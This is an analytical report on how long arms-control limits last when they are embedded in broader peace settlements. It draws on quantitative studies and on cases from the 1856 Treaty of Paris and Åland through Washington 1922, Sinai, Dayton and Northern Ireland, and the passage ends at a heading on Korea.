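Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, assembled data on 43 arms-control negotiations between 1945 and 2010, of which 35 produced an agreement. She left out talks that did not include the United States. She also left out negotiations with much broader goals than arms control, such as those for the Antarctic Treaty, so her data cannot show whether embedding helps.

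Nelson studied which terms make an agreement durable. She thinks governments facing an uncertain future often seek narrow, short deals because these limit what they could lose. But such deals give them little information about each other and little room to adapt when circumstances change. To test this, she scored each agreement from 0 to 7, with one point for breadth and one each for verification, data exchange, review conferences, warnings, lines of communication and other confidence-building measures. States were less likely to withdraw from agreements that scored 4 or more than from those that scored 2 or 3. Adding transparency measures did not seem to make negotiations longer or more likely to fail.

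Breadth in this sense is different from embedding. The CFE Treaty was broad because it limited several types of weapon and provided for inspections, but everything in it concerned armed forces, so it was not embedded. A peace treaty with one sentence banning missiles near the border would contain an embedded arms limit, though a very narrow one. Nelson's result gives a reason to add inspections and data exchange to an arms treaty, but no reason to add provisions on borders or trade.

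One agreement in Nelson's data, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, does reach far beyond weapons. In it, Western and Communist governments made commitments on borders, economic cooperation and human rights, as well as on announcing large military exercises. Nelson counts the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as a violation of the Act, but the governments kept the system of announcements and strengthened it at Stockholm in 1986. That is a point in favour of embedding, though announcing an exercise is a much smaller concession than giving up tanks.

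The evidence for Nelson's main finding is thin. Five agreements scored 0 or 1, 14 scored 2 or 3, 13 scored 4 or 5, and three scored higher. Students coded the cases, and Nelson acknowledges that a second round of coding would have been ideal. When she wrote, 24 of the 35 agreements were still in force. Since then, the United States has left the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory. Russia has left the CFE Treaty, whose endurance Nelson had credited to its intrusive inspections. Only 16 agreements scored 4 or more, so a few such exits could erase the pattern.

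Nelson's cases also show that a treaty's lifespan can be a misleading measure of its success. Six agreements had entered into force and ended by 2013. Three were fixed-term nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted between five and 15 years. The ABM Treaty and COCOM, a Western export-control arrangement, had no end date and lasted about 30 and 45 years. But a treaty has not failed if it runs its full term and a better one replaces it. Nelson also cites Barbara Koremenos's finding that states tend to choose a fixed term and a chance to renegotiate when they are very uncertain about the future, so short treaties may be short because they dealt with harder cases.

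In a master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) looked for features that long-lived arms-control agreements share. The sample was the 29 agreements on Sarah Kreps's list of 48 that had entered into force, and an agreement counted as long-lived if it lasted more than 24 years. Long-lived agreements tended to include at least one nuclear-armed state and to have no provision for transferring technology. Having a body to settle disputes was also associated with a long life and, puzzlingly, so was having no verification.

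The last association probably reflects how demanding the agreements were, although it seems to contradict Nelson. Of the 29 agreements, 17 had no verification, and some of these required little of their members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, is a voluntary arrangement on exports that had been running for 46 years without verification. Budlong quotes the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's observation that states often weaken monitoring or their commitments in case they fail to comply. Budlong does not claim that removing inspections would make a treaty last longer, and suggests that an intermediate level of verification may be ideal.

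The thesis has more serious problems. Most of the agreements that broke its pattern were too recent to have lasted 24 years by 2021. Budlong counts treaties that had a successor as still in force, so SALT I appears long-lived even though its limits on offensive missiles expired after five years. The appendix lists the trilateral test-ban negotiations as an agreement in force since 1997, but those talks never produced a treaty. Budlong also says an agreement needs a nuclear-armed member to last long, yet codes Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone as having no such member and lasting 52 years.

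Only two of the 29 agreements provided for technology transfer, so the finding on it is unreliable. If it were sound, it would matter most for embedding, because a state that accepts a weapons limit in return for reactors or economic relief is trading across issues. Budlong suggests that such promises may have made the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran end sooner, but neither agreement is in the data.

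### Wartime and peacetime agreements in Europe

Lippert used qualitative comparative analysis, as Budlong did, to look for combinations of features shared by agreements with the same outcome, rather than to estimate the average effect of each feature. He chose four features: whether great-power rivals were involved, whether the agreement capped a state's national forces, whether it demilitarised an area, and how much authority it delegated to an outside body.

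The clearest route to failure combined great-power rivalry with national caps, no demilitarised area and no strong outside body. The London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval treaty, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty all fit this description, although the INF Treaty's score of 0.6 means that it was more of a success than a failure. One route to success combined a strong outside body with no great-power rivalry and no national caps, as in Cyprus, Transdniestria and Northern Ireland. Another was a great-power agreement to demilitarise a place, such as the Åland Islands, without a strong outside body.

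These combinations leave much unexplained. The agreements for Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine have the same values on all four features, but those for Kosovo and Georgia score 1, while the Minsk agreements for eastern Ukraine score 0. Lippert suggests that Russia could accept the outcomes in Kosovo and Georgia but saw any loss of influence in Ukraine as a threat to its core security.

Lippert also records whether each agreement followed a war, accompanied a cease-fire or was made in peacetime, which can serve as a rough proxy for whether its arms-control provisions were embedded or stand-alone. The averages in the table were calculated from his scores for this report, and he did not publish them himself. The number of agreements is in brackets.

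| Agreements | After a war or in a cease-fire | In peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.78 (12) | 0.58 (10) |
| With caps on national forces | 0.85 (4) | 0.28 (5) |
| Without caps on national forces | 0.75 (8) | 0.88 (5) |
| With a strong outside body | 0.84 (10) | none |
| Without a strong outside body | 0.50 (2) | 0.58 (10) |

The overall difference of 0.20 could easily be due to chance. If the 22 scores were randomly divided into groups of 12 and 10, the larger group's average would be higher by at least 0.20 about 16% of the time. The result also depends on how the 1954 protocol limiting armaments within the Western European Union is classified, because Lippert labels it both post-war and peacetime. Counting it as peacetime narrows the difference to 0.14, with averages of 0.76 and 0.62.

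The difference is much larger among agreements with national caps, and comparing these with each other is fairer than comparing a cap on a navy with a buffer zone in Cyprus. Random shuffling would produce a gap this large in the same direction only about 3% of the time. But testing several subgroups is likely to produce a striking result by luck, and among the 13 agreements without national caps, the peacetime ones do better. If being part of a settlement generally made arms limits last, the settlement agreements should do better in both groups.

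The four wartime agreements with caps also addressed a different problem from the five peacetime treaties, in which undefeated rivals capped their forces together. The treaties after the two world wars imposed limits on defeated states, and in 1990 Germany accepted a ceiling on its troops in the settlement that allowed it to reunify. Only the Balkan agreement of 1996 resembles the peacetime treaties, and it did not involve great-power rivals.

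Context is also an imperfect proxy for embedding. Lippert classes the Spitsbergen Treaty of 1920 as peacetime, but its ban on fortifications is one article in a treaty that also gave Norway sovereignty over the islands and other states commercial rights there. He also classes as peacetime the Tartu treaty of 1920, which ended a war between Finland and Soviet Russia, and the 1923 Lausanne agreements, although the convention on the Turkish Straits accompanied a peace treaty with Turkey. If these three are moved to the other group, its 15 agreements average 0.79 and the seven remaining peacetime agreements average 0.49. This widens the gap, but scores within the peacetime group vary greatly. The Åland convention and the Montreux Convention on the Turkish Straits both score 1, and the other five are the same great-power treaties that average 0.28.

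Outside bodies are another possible explanation. Ten of the 12 wartime agreements gave substantial authority to an outside body such as the United Nations or NATO, and none of the peacetime ones did. The two wartime exceptions are the Moscow treaty of 1940, which scores 0, and the German settlement of 1990, which scores 1. Because wartime agreements usually had outside bodies and peacetime ones never did, the scores cannot separate the effect of a wider settlement from that of inspectors or peacekeepers on the ground. Fortna's results give some reason to think that peacekeepers matter. If they do, negotiators could try to give a stand-alone agreement a strong outside body too.

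Another problem is that the scores depend partly on whether war followed, so an arms limit can get credit for a peace that had other causes. The agreements after the Second World War, which score 1, are an example. Italy's 1947 peace treaty capped its armed forces, but in 1951 the United States, Britain and France agreed to release it from those limits because they wanted a stronger ally, and the peace lasted much longer than the caps. A limit that the parties kept can also score poorly because war broke out. The naval treaties between the wars score poorly partly because war came, although Lippert points out that limiting warships did little about rivalry on land.

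If we drop the agreements after the Second World War for this reason, and count the German settlement as peacetime because it came 45 years after the fighting stopped, the average among agreements with national caps is 0.70 for two wartime agreements and 0.40 for six peacetime ones. The wartime average then depends entirely on the Balkan agreement and the treaties of 1919 and 1920.

### Limits imposed on a defeated state

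Fred Tanner's *Postwar Arms Control* (1993) is much more pessimistic about arms limits after wars. Lippert quotes Tanner as saying that after a lopsided victory "the chances for lasting arms agreements are almost nil". Tanner argued that the parties share no view of what the post-war order should be, and that negotiators start from scratch each time and care more about ending the war than about building a stable system afterwards. Lippert replies that Tanner may have relied on too few cases.

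Part V of the Treaty of Versailles is the obvious example supporting Tanner's view. It limited the German army to 100,000 men, abolished conscription and banned submarines, tanks and military aircraft. It was fully embedded, as one part of the peace treaty.

How long Part V lasted depends on the measure. It took legal effect in January 1920, and Hitler openly repudiated it in March 1935, when he reintroduced conscription. But compliance broke down in the 1920s, when the German army secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Allied inspectors left in January 1927 because Germany wanted the inspections to end and relations had improved after the Locarno agreements of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders. An embedded limit can therefore lose its verification even when relations are improving, if governments treat ending inspections as a concession they can trade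 for goodwill.

Reparations effectively ended in 1932, but the arms limits in Part V remained legally in force for almost three more years, so the failure of one part of the treaty did not automatically end the other. Part V's link to general disarmament did more damage. Its opening words presented German disarmament as a step towards limiting the armaments of all nations. When the other powers failed to agree on such limits, German governments could argue that the bargain was broken, and Hitler used this argument in 1935. A stand-alone treaty could contain the same promise and have the same weakness.

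Even so, Tanner's "almost nil" is too strong. One of Lippert's cases, the Moscow treaty that ended the Winter War in 1940, supports Tanner, since Finland and the Soviet Union were fighting again in little over a year. But Lippert's Kosovo case counts against Tanner's claim. NATO had clearly defeated Yugoslavia in 1999, and Lippert thinks this made Yugoslavia and Russia less likely to contest the terms.

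The treaties after the two world wars are harder to explain. Both groups have the same values on all four of Lippert's features (strong outside control, national caps, demilitarised areas and great-power rivalry), but the treaties after the first war score 0.4 and those after the second score 1. Lippert suggests that the defeated countries lost the desire for another great war after 1945, a change of the kind interwar writers had called "moral disarmament". The defeated states also had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the victors. Italy, for example, joined NATO in 1949.

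## Different fates of limits from the same settlement

A single settlement often contains several promises, and some last much longer than others. These promises share the same parties, date and preceding war, so comparing them reduces the selection effect, although some limits restrict a state far more than others. The four settlements below are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they show how a limit can outlast the rest of a bargain, but not how often this happens.

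### The Black Sea and the Åland Islands, 1856

The Treaty of Paris ended the Crimean War, which Russia had lost to Britain, France, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire. The treaty closed the Black Sea to warships and barred Russia and the Ottomans from keeping naval arsenals on its shores. A convention annexed to the treaty allowed each of the two empires only ten small vessels on the sea. Russia signed another annexed convention with Britain and France on the Åland Islands, which lie between Finland and Sweden and then belonged to Russia. According to *Åland in European security policy*, this convention forbade Russia to fortify the islands or keep military or naval forces there.

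In October 1870 Russia's foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, announced that Russia would no longer observe the Black Sea limits. Britain, France and Austria had promised in 1856 to treat any breach of the treaty as a cause for war. But Prussia had just defeated the main French armies, and nobody was willing to fight over Russian warships. Gorchakov justified the decision partly by pointing to breaches elsewhere in the settlement, such as the union of Moldavia and Wallachia, two principalities that the powers had agreed to keep separate. A conference in London declared in January 1871 that no state could leave a treaty without the others' consent, and two months later it agreed to end the limits.

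The Åland limits lasted much longer. Russia tried to have them lifted in 1907 and 1908, but gave up after Sweden and Britain objected. It then fortified the islands during the First World War with the consent of Britain and France, by then its allies. After Finland became independent in 1917, it won a dispute with Sweden over who owned the islands, and in October 1921 ten states signed a new convention. In the preamble, as published in FCDO (1922), they promised to carry out Russia's undertaking of 1856 "without any restriction". The convention also made the islands neutral in wartime and provided that its terms would stay in force whatever changed in the Baltic.

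Finland put troops on Åland during its Winter War with the Soviet Union in 1939–40, and again from 1941 to 1944, while fighting alongside Germany. The ban returned after each war. Hannikainen (1994) counts a 1940 treaty between Finland and the Soviet Union among the main legal sources of the islands' status, and the 1947 peace treaty confirmed it again. Åland's demilitarisation is therefore better described as a rule that governments have renewed several times, with different parties, than as one unbroken agreement.

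Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Finland's decision to join NATO reopened the question. Alpo Rusi, a former adviser to the Finnish president, told AFP in 2022 that the islands were the weak point in the country's defence (*Ukraine war sparks debate over Finland's 'Achilles heel'*). The worry is that an attacker could reach them before Finnish troops did. Defenders of the status reply that the 1921 convention lets Finland repel a sudden attack. *170 Years Without a Garrison* (The Northern Voices) adds that none of the four treaties has an exit clause. Finland joined NATO in April 2023 without changing the islands' status, and Lippert still listed the convention as in force in 2025.

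Åland's terms probably lasted longer because they burdened Russia less, not because they were in a separate text. Both annexed conventions had the same legal force as the treaty itself, and the one on Black Sea vessels ended in 1871 with the articles it accompanied. The Black Sea clauses left Russia's whole southern coast without a navy, while the Ottomans could keep a fleet beyond the Straits and bring it in if war came. Keeping a few Baltic islands unarmed was much easier. However, the Black Sea burden was partly a matter of pride, since Russia was slow to rebuild its fleet and still had few warships there when it fought the Ottomans in 1877.

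The best rival explanation is that the Åland limits lasted because Sweden was close by and wanted them kept. Sweden always had reason to worry about foreign guns near Stockholm, and Lippert thinks it arguably had the strongest naval forces in the Baltic in 1921. Britain and France, by contrast, were far from the Black Sea, and their interest in keeping Russia weak there depended on an alliance that had collapsed by 1870.

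### Navies, islands and China, 1922

The Washington Conference of 1921–22 produced three main treaties, each with its own text. In the Five-Power Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their battleships and aircraft carriers. Japan could have three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain had. In the Four-Power Treaty, all of these states except Italy agreed to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult in a dispute. In the Nine-Power Treaty, the five naval powers joined China, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal in promising to respect China's independence and territory.

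None of the treaties was conditional on the others, but the governments had accepted them as one bargain. Japan settled for a smaller navy after the United States and Britain promised in the naval treaty not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. The United States accepted weak bases near China partly because Japan had promised to respect China's independence.

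In September 1931 the Japanese army began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The following February, the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, published a letter to Senator William Borah. He wrote that the United States had given up its lead in battleships and left Guam and the Philippines without stronger defences because it relied on the promises about China. He implied that the United States might reconsider its own promises if Japan ignored those. None of the treaty texts contained this link, and his government did not act on it. Until 1934 it did not even plan to build all the ships that the naval limits allowed.

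The naval limits therefore lasted five years longer than the settlement on China. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the naval treaty ended on 31 December 1936, the earliest date its exit clause permitted. Until then the parties largely kept to the caps on battleships, though Japan built cruisers heavier than it declared, and there were no inspectors to detect this. The Nine-Power Treaty had no end date, so it was still legally in force when Japan invaded much of the rest of China in 1937, but it no longer gave China any protection.

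The breakdown over China may not have caused the end of the naval limits, since Japan might well have left the naval treaty in 1936 even if its army had stayed out of Manchuria. Many Japanese admirals had resented the ratio since 1922. When a civilian government accepted limits on cruisers in 1930, the naval staff accused it of overriding their advice, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November. The growing power of the armed forces over civilian cabinets helps explain both the seizure of Manchuria and the exit from the naval treaty.

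A single treaty would probably not have restrained Japan either. It would have given Washington legal grounds to suspend the naval limits as soon as Japan broke its promises on China, so the limits might have ended earlier. With separate treaties and a fixed minimum term, the other powers could condemn the occupation without deciding whether to start a naval race during the Depression.

### Sinai and Palestinian autonomy, 1978–79

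Egypt and Israel agreed two frameworks at Camp David in September 1978. One promised autonomy to the Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza and left the details to later talks. The other set out the terms of a peace treaty under which Israel would return the Sinai peninsula, which it had captured from Egypt in 1967. The two governments signed that treaty in March 1979, together with a letter on autonomy that Derechos' *Peace Agreements* records as an additional agreement. In the letter, they aimed to finish the autonomy talks within a year.

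The negotiators missed their target date. Egypt suspended the talks more than once, and they ended for good after Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982. By then Israel had completed its withdrawal from Sinai on schedule, and the limits on forces there were fully in place.

The treaty's drafters had prepared for this in Article VI, which commits each side to fulfil its obligations independently of any instrument outside the treaty. Egypt had wanted to tie the treaty more firmly to Palestinian autonomy, because other Arab governments accused it of abandoning the Palestinians. It got only an agreed minute, which states that Article VI should not contradict the Camp David framework and then adds that this does not contravene Article VI. The wording is ambiguous, but Egypt had no clear right to move tanks across Sinai when the autonomy talks stalled.

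The treaty divides the border region into four zones, from west to east:

- In Zone A, next to the Suez Canal, Egypt may keep one mechanised division, with up to 22,000 personnel and 230 tanks.
- In Zone B, in central Sinai, it may keep up to 4,000 border troops with light weapons.
- In Zone C, along the border and the Gulf of Aqaba, it may keep only lightly armed civil police, alongside an international force.
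- In Zone D, a narrow strip inside Israel, Israel may keep up to 4,000 infantry but no tanks.

The treaty also provides for verification at least twice a month, and within 48 hours of a request from either side (Dipublico, *Egypt-Israel, Peace Treaty*). The United Nations was supposed to carry out the verification, but the Soviet Union threatened to veto the UN force, so Egypt and Israel signed a protocol in August 1981 creating the Multinational Force and Observers, an independent body with strong American backing. The protocol entered into force separately from the peace treaty but used the treaty's procedure for disputes (MFO, 1981). The parties could replace the monitors without reopening the limits because the monitoring arrangements and the limits were in separate texts.

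Egypt and Israel can also permit extra forces without amending the treaty, through the Agreed Activities Mechanism. In 2005 they agreed that Egypt could station 750 border guards opposite Gaza. After 2011, Israel accepted much larger deployments, including tanks and aircraft, so that Egypt could fight jihadist groups in northern Sinai. These exceptions probably helped the treaty survive, since Egypt would otherwise have had to choose between obeying it and controlling its own territory. But they have also made compliance harder to judge, because outsiders cannot easily tell an agreed deployment from a violation.

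This problem became public during the war in Gaza. Egyptian officials objected when Israeli troops took control of the Gaza side of the border in May 2024. In 2025 Israeli officials accused Egypt of keeping more forces in Sinai than the two sides had agreed and of building facilities suited to offensive operations, and in September they asked the United States to press Egypt to scale back this buildup. Egypt replied that its forces were there to secure the border and that it had coordinated their deployment with the other parties to the treaty. The Israeli press reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was delaying a large sale of natural gas to Egypt over the issue. He approved the sale that December, and the treaty remained in force.

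The comparison with autonomy is uneven, because the Sinai limits were definite obligations and the autonomy framework was mostly a promise to negotiate. Even so, the Sinai limits survived the failure of the autonomy half of Camp David. The strongest rival explanation for their survival is that neither state had much to gain from fighting again. CIA's *The Arab-Israeli Military Balance*, a declassified estimate written around the time of the treaty, judged that Israel could defeat all the Arab forces, including Egypt's. Egypt had also recovered Sinai and begun to receive large amounts of American aid, and breaking the treaty would have put both at risk. The arms limits may have lasted because they were embedded in a peace that both sides valued, while the autonomy framework, which neither would go to war over, failed on its own.

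### Three arms-control articles at Dayton, 1995

The Dayton Peace Agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in December 1995, is the closest comparison because three articles of one annex each called for a separate arms-control agreement. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include nearly all European states, the United States and Russia, was to help with all three. The table draws on the text of *Annex 1B* published by the Office of the High Representative (OHR), which oversees the civilian side of the settlement, and on Fladeboe's *Finalizing the Dayton Peace Accords* (2003).

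| | Article II | Article IV | Article V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Bosnia and its two entities | The same three, Croatia and Yugoslavia | 20 states in and beyond the region |
| Deadline | 45 days | 180 days | None |
| Fallback if talks failed | None | Fixed limits | None |
| Outcome | Confidence-building measures, January 1996 | Binding caps and inspections, June 1996 | Voluntary measures, July 2001 |
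| Later history | Ended by consent, September 2004 | Still in force | Took effect in January 2002 |

Article IV led to the Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control, signed in Florence and often called the Florence Agreement. It caps tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. If the parties had not agreed on numbers within 180 days, Annex 1-B would have set them in the ratio 5:2:2 for Yugoslavia (then Serbia and Montenegro), Croatia and Bosnia, roughly in line with their populations. These limits would have been based on Yugoslavia's existing holdings, so if it had owned 1,000 tanks, it could have kept 750, and Croatia and Bosnia could each have had 300. Bosnia's share would have been split two to one between its entities, the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska, which still had separate armies.

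The parties signed on 14 June 1996, three days after the 180-day deadline, and their limits follow the fallback ratio almost exactly. Yugoslavia could have up to 1,025 tanks, and Croatia and Bosnia 410 each, with 273 of Bosnia's going to the Federation and 137 to Republika Srpska. Blocking the talks would therefore not have won any government a much better ratio. Djokic (2025), in *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans*, agrees that the guidelines set at Dayton sped up the negotiations.

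The caps were fairly mild for at least one party. Croatia's foreign minister, Mate Granić, said at the signing that his country would not have to disarm and could modernise its weapons up to the agreed limits, according to the Croatian news agency Hina. By November 1997 all the parties had made the required cuts, and the OSCE noted that they had gone slightly further. The parties destroyed 10,292 weapons in the first 25 years, including later voluntary cuts, according to Croatia's foreign ministry (*The Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control*, 2021). Djokic finds that every party's holdings have stayed well below the ceilings, which may be due as much to small defence budgets as to the agreement.

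Inspections were more demanding. The parties declare where they keep their weapons and cannot refuse an inspection at a declared site. Inspectors need not name the site until they have entered the country. The OSCE's *Joint statement of the States Parties to the Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms* (2026) reports 843 inspections over 30 years, plus 129 to check that weapons had been destroyed. The number of sites has fallen from 254 to 78 as armies have shrunk, so fewer inspections are now needed.

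The agreement has survived several tests. Yugoslavia suspended it during the NATO bombing in spring 1999 but resumed implementation soon afterwards. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, so claims that implementation has been continuous are slightly overstated. Until 2014 an OSCE representative chaired meetings and resolved disputes, and OSCE assistants took an active part in inspections. An amendment signed that year abolished the representative's post and replaced the assistants with guest observers, who only watch. The parties have run the system themselves since 2015, with the OSCE hosting their meetings and keeping their records. Any party could have withdrawn after the first 42 months, but none has.

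Meanwhile, Bosnia's politics have stalled. Milorad Dodik, who led Republika Srpska for many years, repeatedly threatened to secede, and his allies passed laws that weakened the central government. The United States lifted its sanctions on him in October 2025, and Defense News' *Fragile Bosnia pops up as test case for Europe* (2026) reports fears that this will encourage separatists. Yet the information exchanges and inspections have continued. Djokic attributes this partly to politicians leaving the work to a small group of officers and diplomats, some of whom have done it for over ten years and know one another well. The public hears little about it, which protects the agreement from nationalist campaigns but also means it does little to reassure anyone.

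The caps may also be losing relevance. Serbia has bought armed drones and Croatia has ordered some, but the parties cannot agree whether to count them as combat aircraft. Most police weapons are outside the limits, and police in Republika Srpska have been acquiring armoured vehicles. The military analyst Antonio Prlenda told the Bosnian publication Slobodna Bosna that states were bypassing the control system and upsetting the regional balance (*Vojni analitičar Antonio Prlenda za 'SB'*, 2026). In their 2026 joint statement, the parties called modernisation important. The Florence Agreement remains in force, and the parties still comply with it and verify compliance, but the weapons it covers have become a smaller part of the military problem.

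The Article II agreement ended sooner, but it did not fail. It required Bosnia's two armies to exchange information, restrict some deployments and set up liaison missions. By 2004 the country was reforming its defence system and, according to the OSCE, the parties decided that they had fully implemented the agreement. The two armies merged soon afterwards. Ending the agreement looked sensible, but Djokic points out that nothing now provides for similar confidence-building inside Bosnia, which has rival police forces. If the parties had suspended the agreement instead, they could have revived it when relations worsened.

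Article V produced much less, despite high hopes. Fladeboe describes it as a last-minute addition, apparently made at Yugoslavia's request, with no guidance on what the agreement should contain. The Kosovo war delayed the talks by about a year. Thirteen of the 20 states already had limits under the CFE Treaty, and several did not want more. Others were reluctant to sign anything with Yugoslavia while Slobodan Milošević was in power. The final document recommends extra inspections and information exchanges but requires neither. All three articles came from the same annex and led to separate texts, so Article V's weaker result had much to do with the number of states and the lack of a deadline or fallback.

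Outside power is the main rival explanation for the success of the Florence Agreement. NATO sent about 60,000 troops to Bosnia in 1995, and a smaller European Union force has been there since 2004. The parties were also poor, tired of war and hoping to join the EU or NATO. But most of the states involved in Article V faced the same conditions, and it did not produce binding limits.

### Separate text, mild burden or outside monitors

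The four settlements do not support a simple rule that limits last longer in a separate text. The Washington naval limits were in a separate treaty and ended within 15 years, while the Sinai limits are in an annex to a peace treaty and have lasted more than 45 years. The limits on Black Sea vessels and on Åland were both in annexed conventions, but only the Åland limits lasted. Legal separation helped the naval limits after 1931 and the Sinai limits after the autonomy talks failed, though in Sinai the separation came from Article VI of the peace treaty rather than from a stand-alone arms treaty.

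Outside monitoring does not explain every case either. It was probably important in Sinai and in the first years of the Florence Agreement, when former enemies had little reason to believe one another's figures. But Åland has had no permanent international inspectorate, and the Florence Agreement continued after the OSCE gave up its active role. Monitors may be most useful while the parties are learning to trust the system. None of the three limits that states repudiated, left or widely breached during war had outside inspectors. But the states in those cases also had strong reasons to rearm, and inspectors alone could not have stopped them.

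The explanation that best fits the record is that states keep limits that burden them only mildly. Florence left most armies room to modernise, and the Åland limits covered only a small area, while Russia and Japan thought the Black Sea and Washington limits kept them permanently inferior. It would be circular to call a limit mild because a state kept it, but Japanese admirals complained in 1922 and Granić expressed satisfaction in 1996, long before anyone knew how either agreement would turn out.

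Sinai is the hardest case for this explanation, because Egypt still cannot freely station its army on a large part of its own territory. Egypt accepted this limit in return for getting the territory back, and Israel has allowed exceptions when the original limits became impractical. A heavy limit can therefore last if a state would lose something it values more by breaking it, whereas by 1870 Russia could discard the Black Sea clauses and lose almost nothing.

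## Embedded limits when the peace process stalled

Egypt and Israel had already carried out the Sinai limits when the Palestinian autonomy talks failed in 1982. In the five cases below, the parties were still disarming or negotiating when the wider process ran into trouble, so at least one of them could hold back a step. The limit may then freeze, with nobody taking the next step. A party may instead use it as leverage, either by refusing to disarm until it gets something else or by withholding a concession until the other side disarms. The parties may also carry on with the limit despite the trouble. Most of these cases went through more than one of these outcomes.

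### Northern Ireland

In April 1998 the British and Irish governments and most of Northern Ireland's parties reached the Belfast Agreement, after a conflict that had killed about 3,500 people. Unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland, would share power in a devolved government. The agreement also provided for the early release of paramilitary prisoners, police reform and a smaller British military presence.

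The largest armed group, the Provisional IRA, was not a party to the agreement. Its political ally, Sinn Féin, and the other parties promised to use "any influence they may have" to get all paramilitary groups to disarm by May 2000, "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement". Sinn Féin took the second phrase to mean that disarmament would follow once the rest of the agreement was working. The Ulster Unionist leader, David Trimble, did not want to govern with Sinn Féin while the IRA kept its weapons. The agreement did not make taking office conditional on disarmament, but Prime Minister Tony Blair had told Trimble in a letter on the day of the agreement that disarmament should begin straight away.

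An international commission under a retired Canadian general, John de Chastelain, oversaw disarmament. Britain and Ireland had created it in 1997 through a treaty and laws of their own, so it did not depend on the devolved government.

That government took office in December 1999, after Trimble agreed to enter it before the IRA had given up any weapons. He expected disarmament to start within about two months. It didn't, and in February 2000 Britain suspended the new institutions to stop him from resigning. The IRA then broke off contact with the commission. In May it promised to put its arms "completely and verifiably" beyond use and to let two foreign statesmen, Martti Ahtisaari and Cyril Ramaphosa, inspect some of its arms dumps. Devolved government resumed, but the IRA still destroyed nothing. Trimble resigned as first minister in July 2001, and Britain suspended the institutions twice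 more, for a day each time, to gain time for negotiation.

The IRA destroyed its first weapons in October 2001. It was under pressure from Trimble's resignation and from Colombia's arrest that August of three Irish republicans suspected of training guerrillas. After the attacks of 11 September, its American sympathisers also had much less patience with armed groups. The IRA destroyed more weapons in April 2002. In October 2002 Britain suspended devolution for the fourth time, because of an alleged IRA spy ring in the parliament buildings, and the IRA again stopped talking to the commission.

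The IRA destroyed more weapons in October 2003 but insisted on secrecy, so de Chastelain could not tell unionists what had been destroyed. Trimble then halted the deal meant to restore devolution. Another deal failed in December 2004 because Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party, by then the largest unionist party, wanted photographs of the disarmament and the IRA refused. In September 2005 the commission reported that the IRA had put all its arms beyond use. A Catholic priest and a Methodist minister also witnessed the process.

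Devolved government did not return until May 2007, so the IRA finished disarming while the institutions at the centre of the settlement were suspended. The commission helped make this possible by staying in place both times the IRA broke off contact with it, which allowed the IRA to resume talks later.

Both sides had used the weapons as leverage. Sinn Féin kept the attention of two prime ministers, and its leaders gained time to win over reluctant IRA members. Unionists used their seats in government to demand disarmament. Britain gave up some of its leverage by releasing more than 400 prisoners by July 2000 without waiting for the IRA to disarm. Trimble lost the most, as his party fell behind Paisley's in the 2003 election. By 2005 the weapons were hurting Sinn Féin too. Police blamed the IRA for a £26.5 million bank robbery, and the killing of a Belfast man, Robert McCartney, by IRA members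 had caused outrage among the party's own voters.

### The Middle East talks of 1992–95

The Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) working group was one of five groups that followed the Madrid peace conference of 1991. The United States and Russia chaired it. Israel, the Palestinians and about a dozen Arab governments took part, but Syria and Lebanon refused to attend until Israel made progress in its direct talks with them. The organisers did not invite Iran, Iraq or Libya.

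ACRS depended politically on the rest of the peace process, though no clause tied them together. Most of the Arab governments did not recognise Israel and would have been unlikely to send officers to meet Israeli ones without a peace process under way. This link helped ACRS at first. After Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the Oslo accord in September 1993, the delegates drafted rules on giving notice of large military exercises, preventing incidents at sea and rescuing sailors. They also began work on a communications network and agreed to set up a regional security centre in Amman.

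Israel and Egypt could not agree on how to handle nuclear weapons, which Israel is widely believed to have but neither confirms nor denies having. Israel wanted to begin with small measures and discuss a zone free of weapons of mass destruction only after it had made peace with the whole region, including Iran and Iraq. Egypt wanted to deal with Israel's nuclear status from the start. The dispute became urgent because members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide in spring 1995 whether to extend it indefinitely, and Egypt would lose bargaining power once they had. Egypt would not let the other work go ahead without nuclear talks, which Israel refused to hold. The full group met for the last time in December 1994, and its work stopped during 1995.

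The wider peace process was slow by then, but it had not stopped. Israel made peace with Jordan in October 1994 and signed a second Oslo agreement in September 1995. ACRS ended mainly because the arms talks linked procedures for rescuing sailors, which met little opposition, to a nuclear dispute that nobody could settle. The slow peace process contributed by keeping Syria away and giving Israel a reason to postpone the nuclear question. It mattered more after an Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in November 1995 and Netanyahu won the May 1996 election, because there was then too little goodwill to revive the group.

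Egypt used the smaller measures as leverage and gained little. The 1995 treaty conference called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction but did not name Israel, which has still not joined the treaty. Israel gave up nothing by letting the talks lapse. Egypt may also have been glad to slow Israel's acceptance by Gulf and North African states, because that acceptance threatened Egypt's leading role in the region.

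In Article 4 of their peace treaty, Israel and Jordan promised to work through the ACRS working group towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. This embedded clause is still in force with the rest of the treaty, but the group has not met for about thirty years.

### Korea

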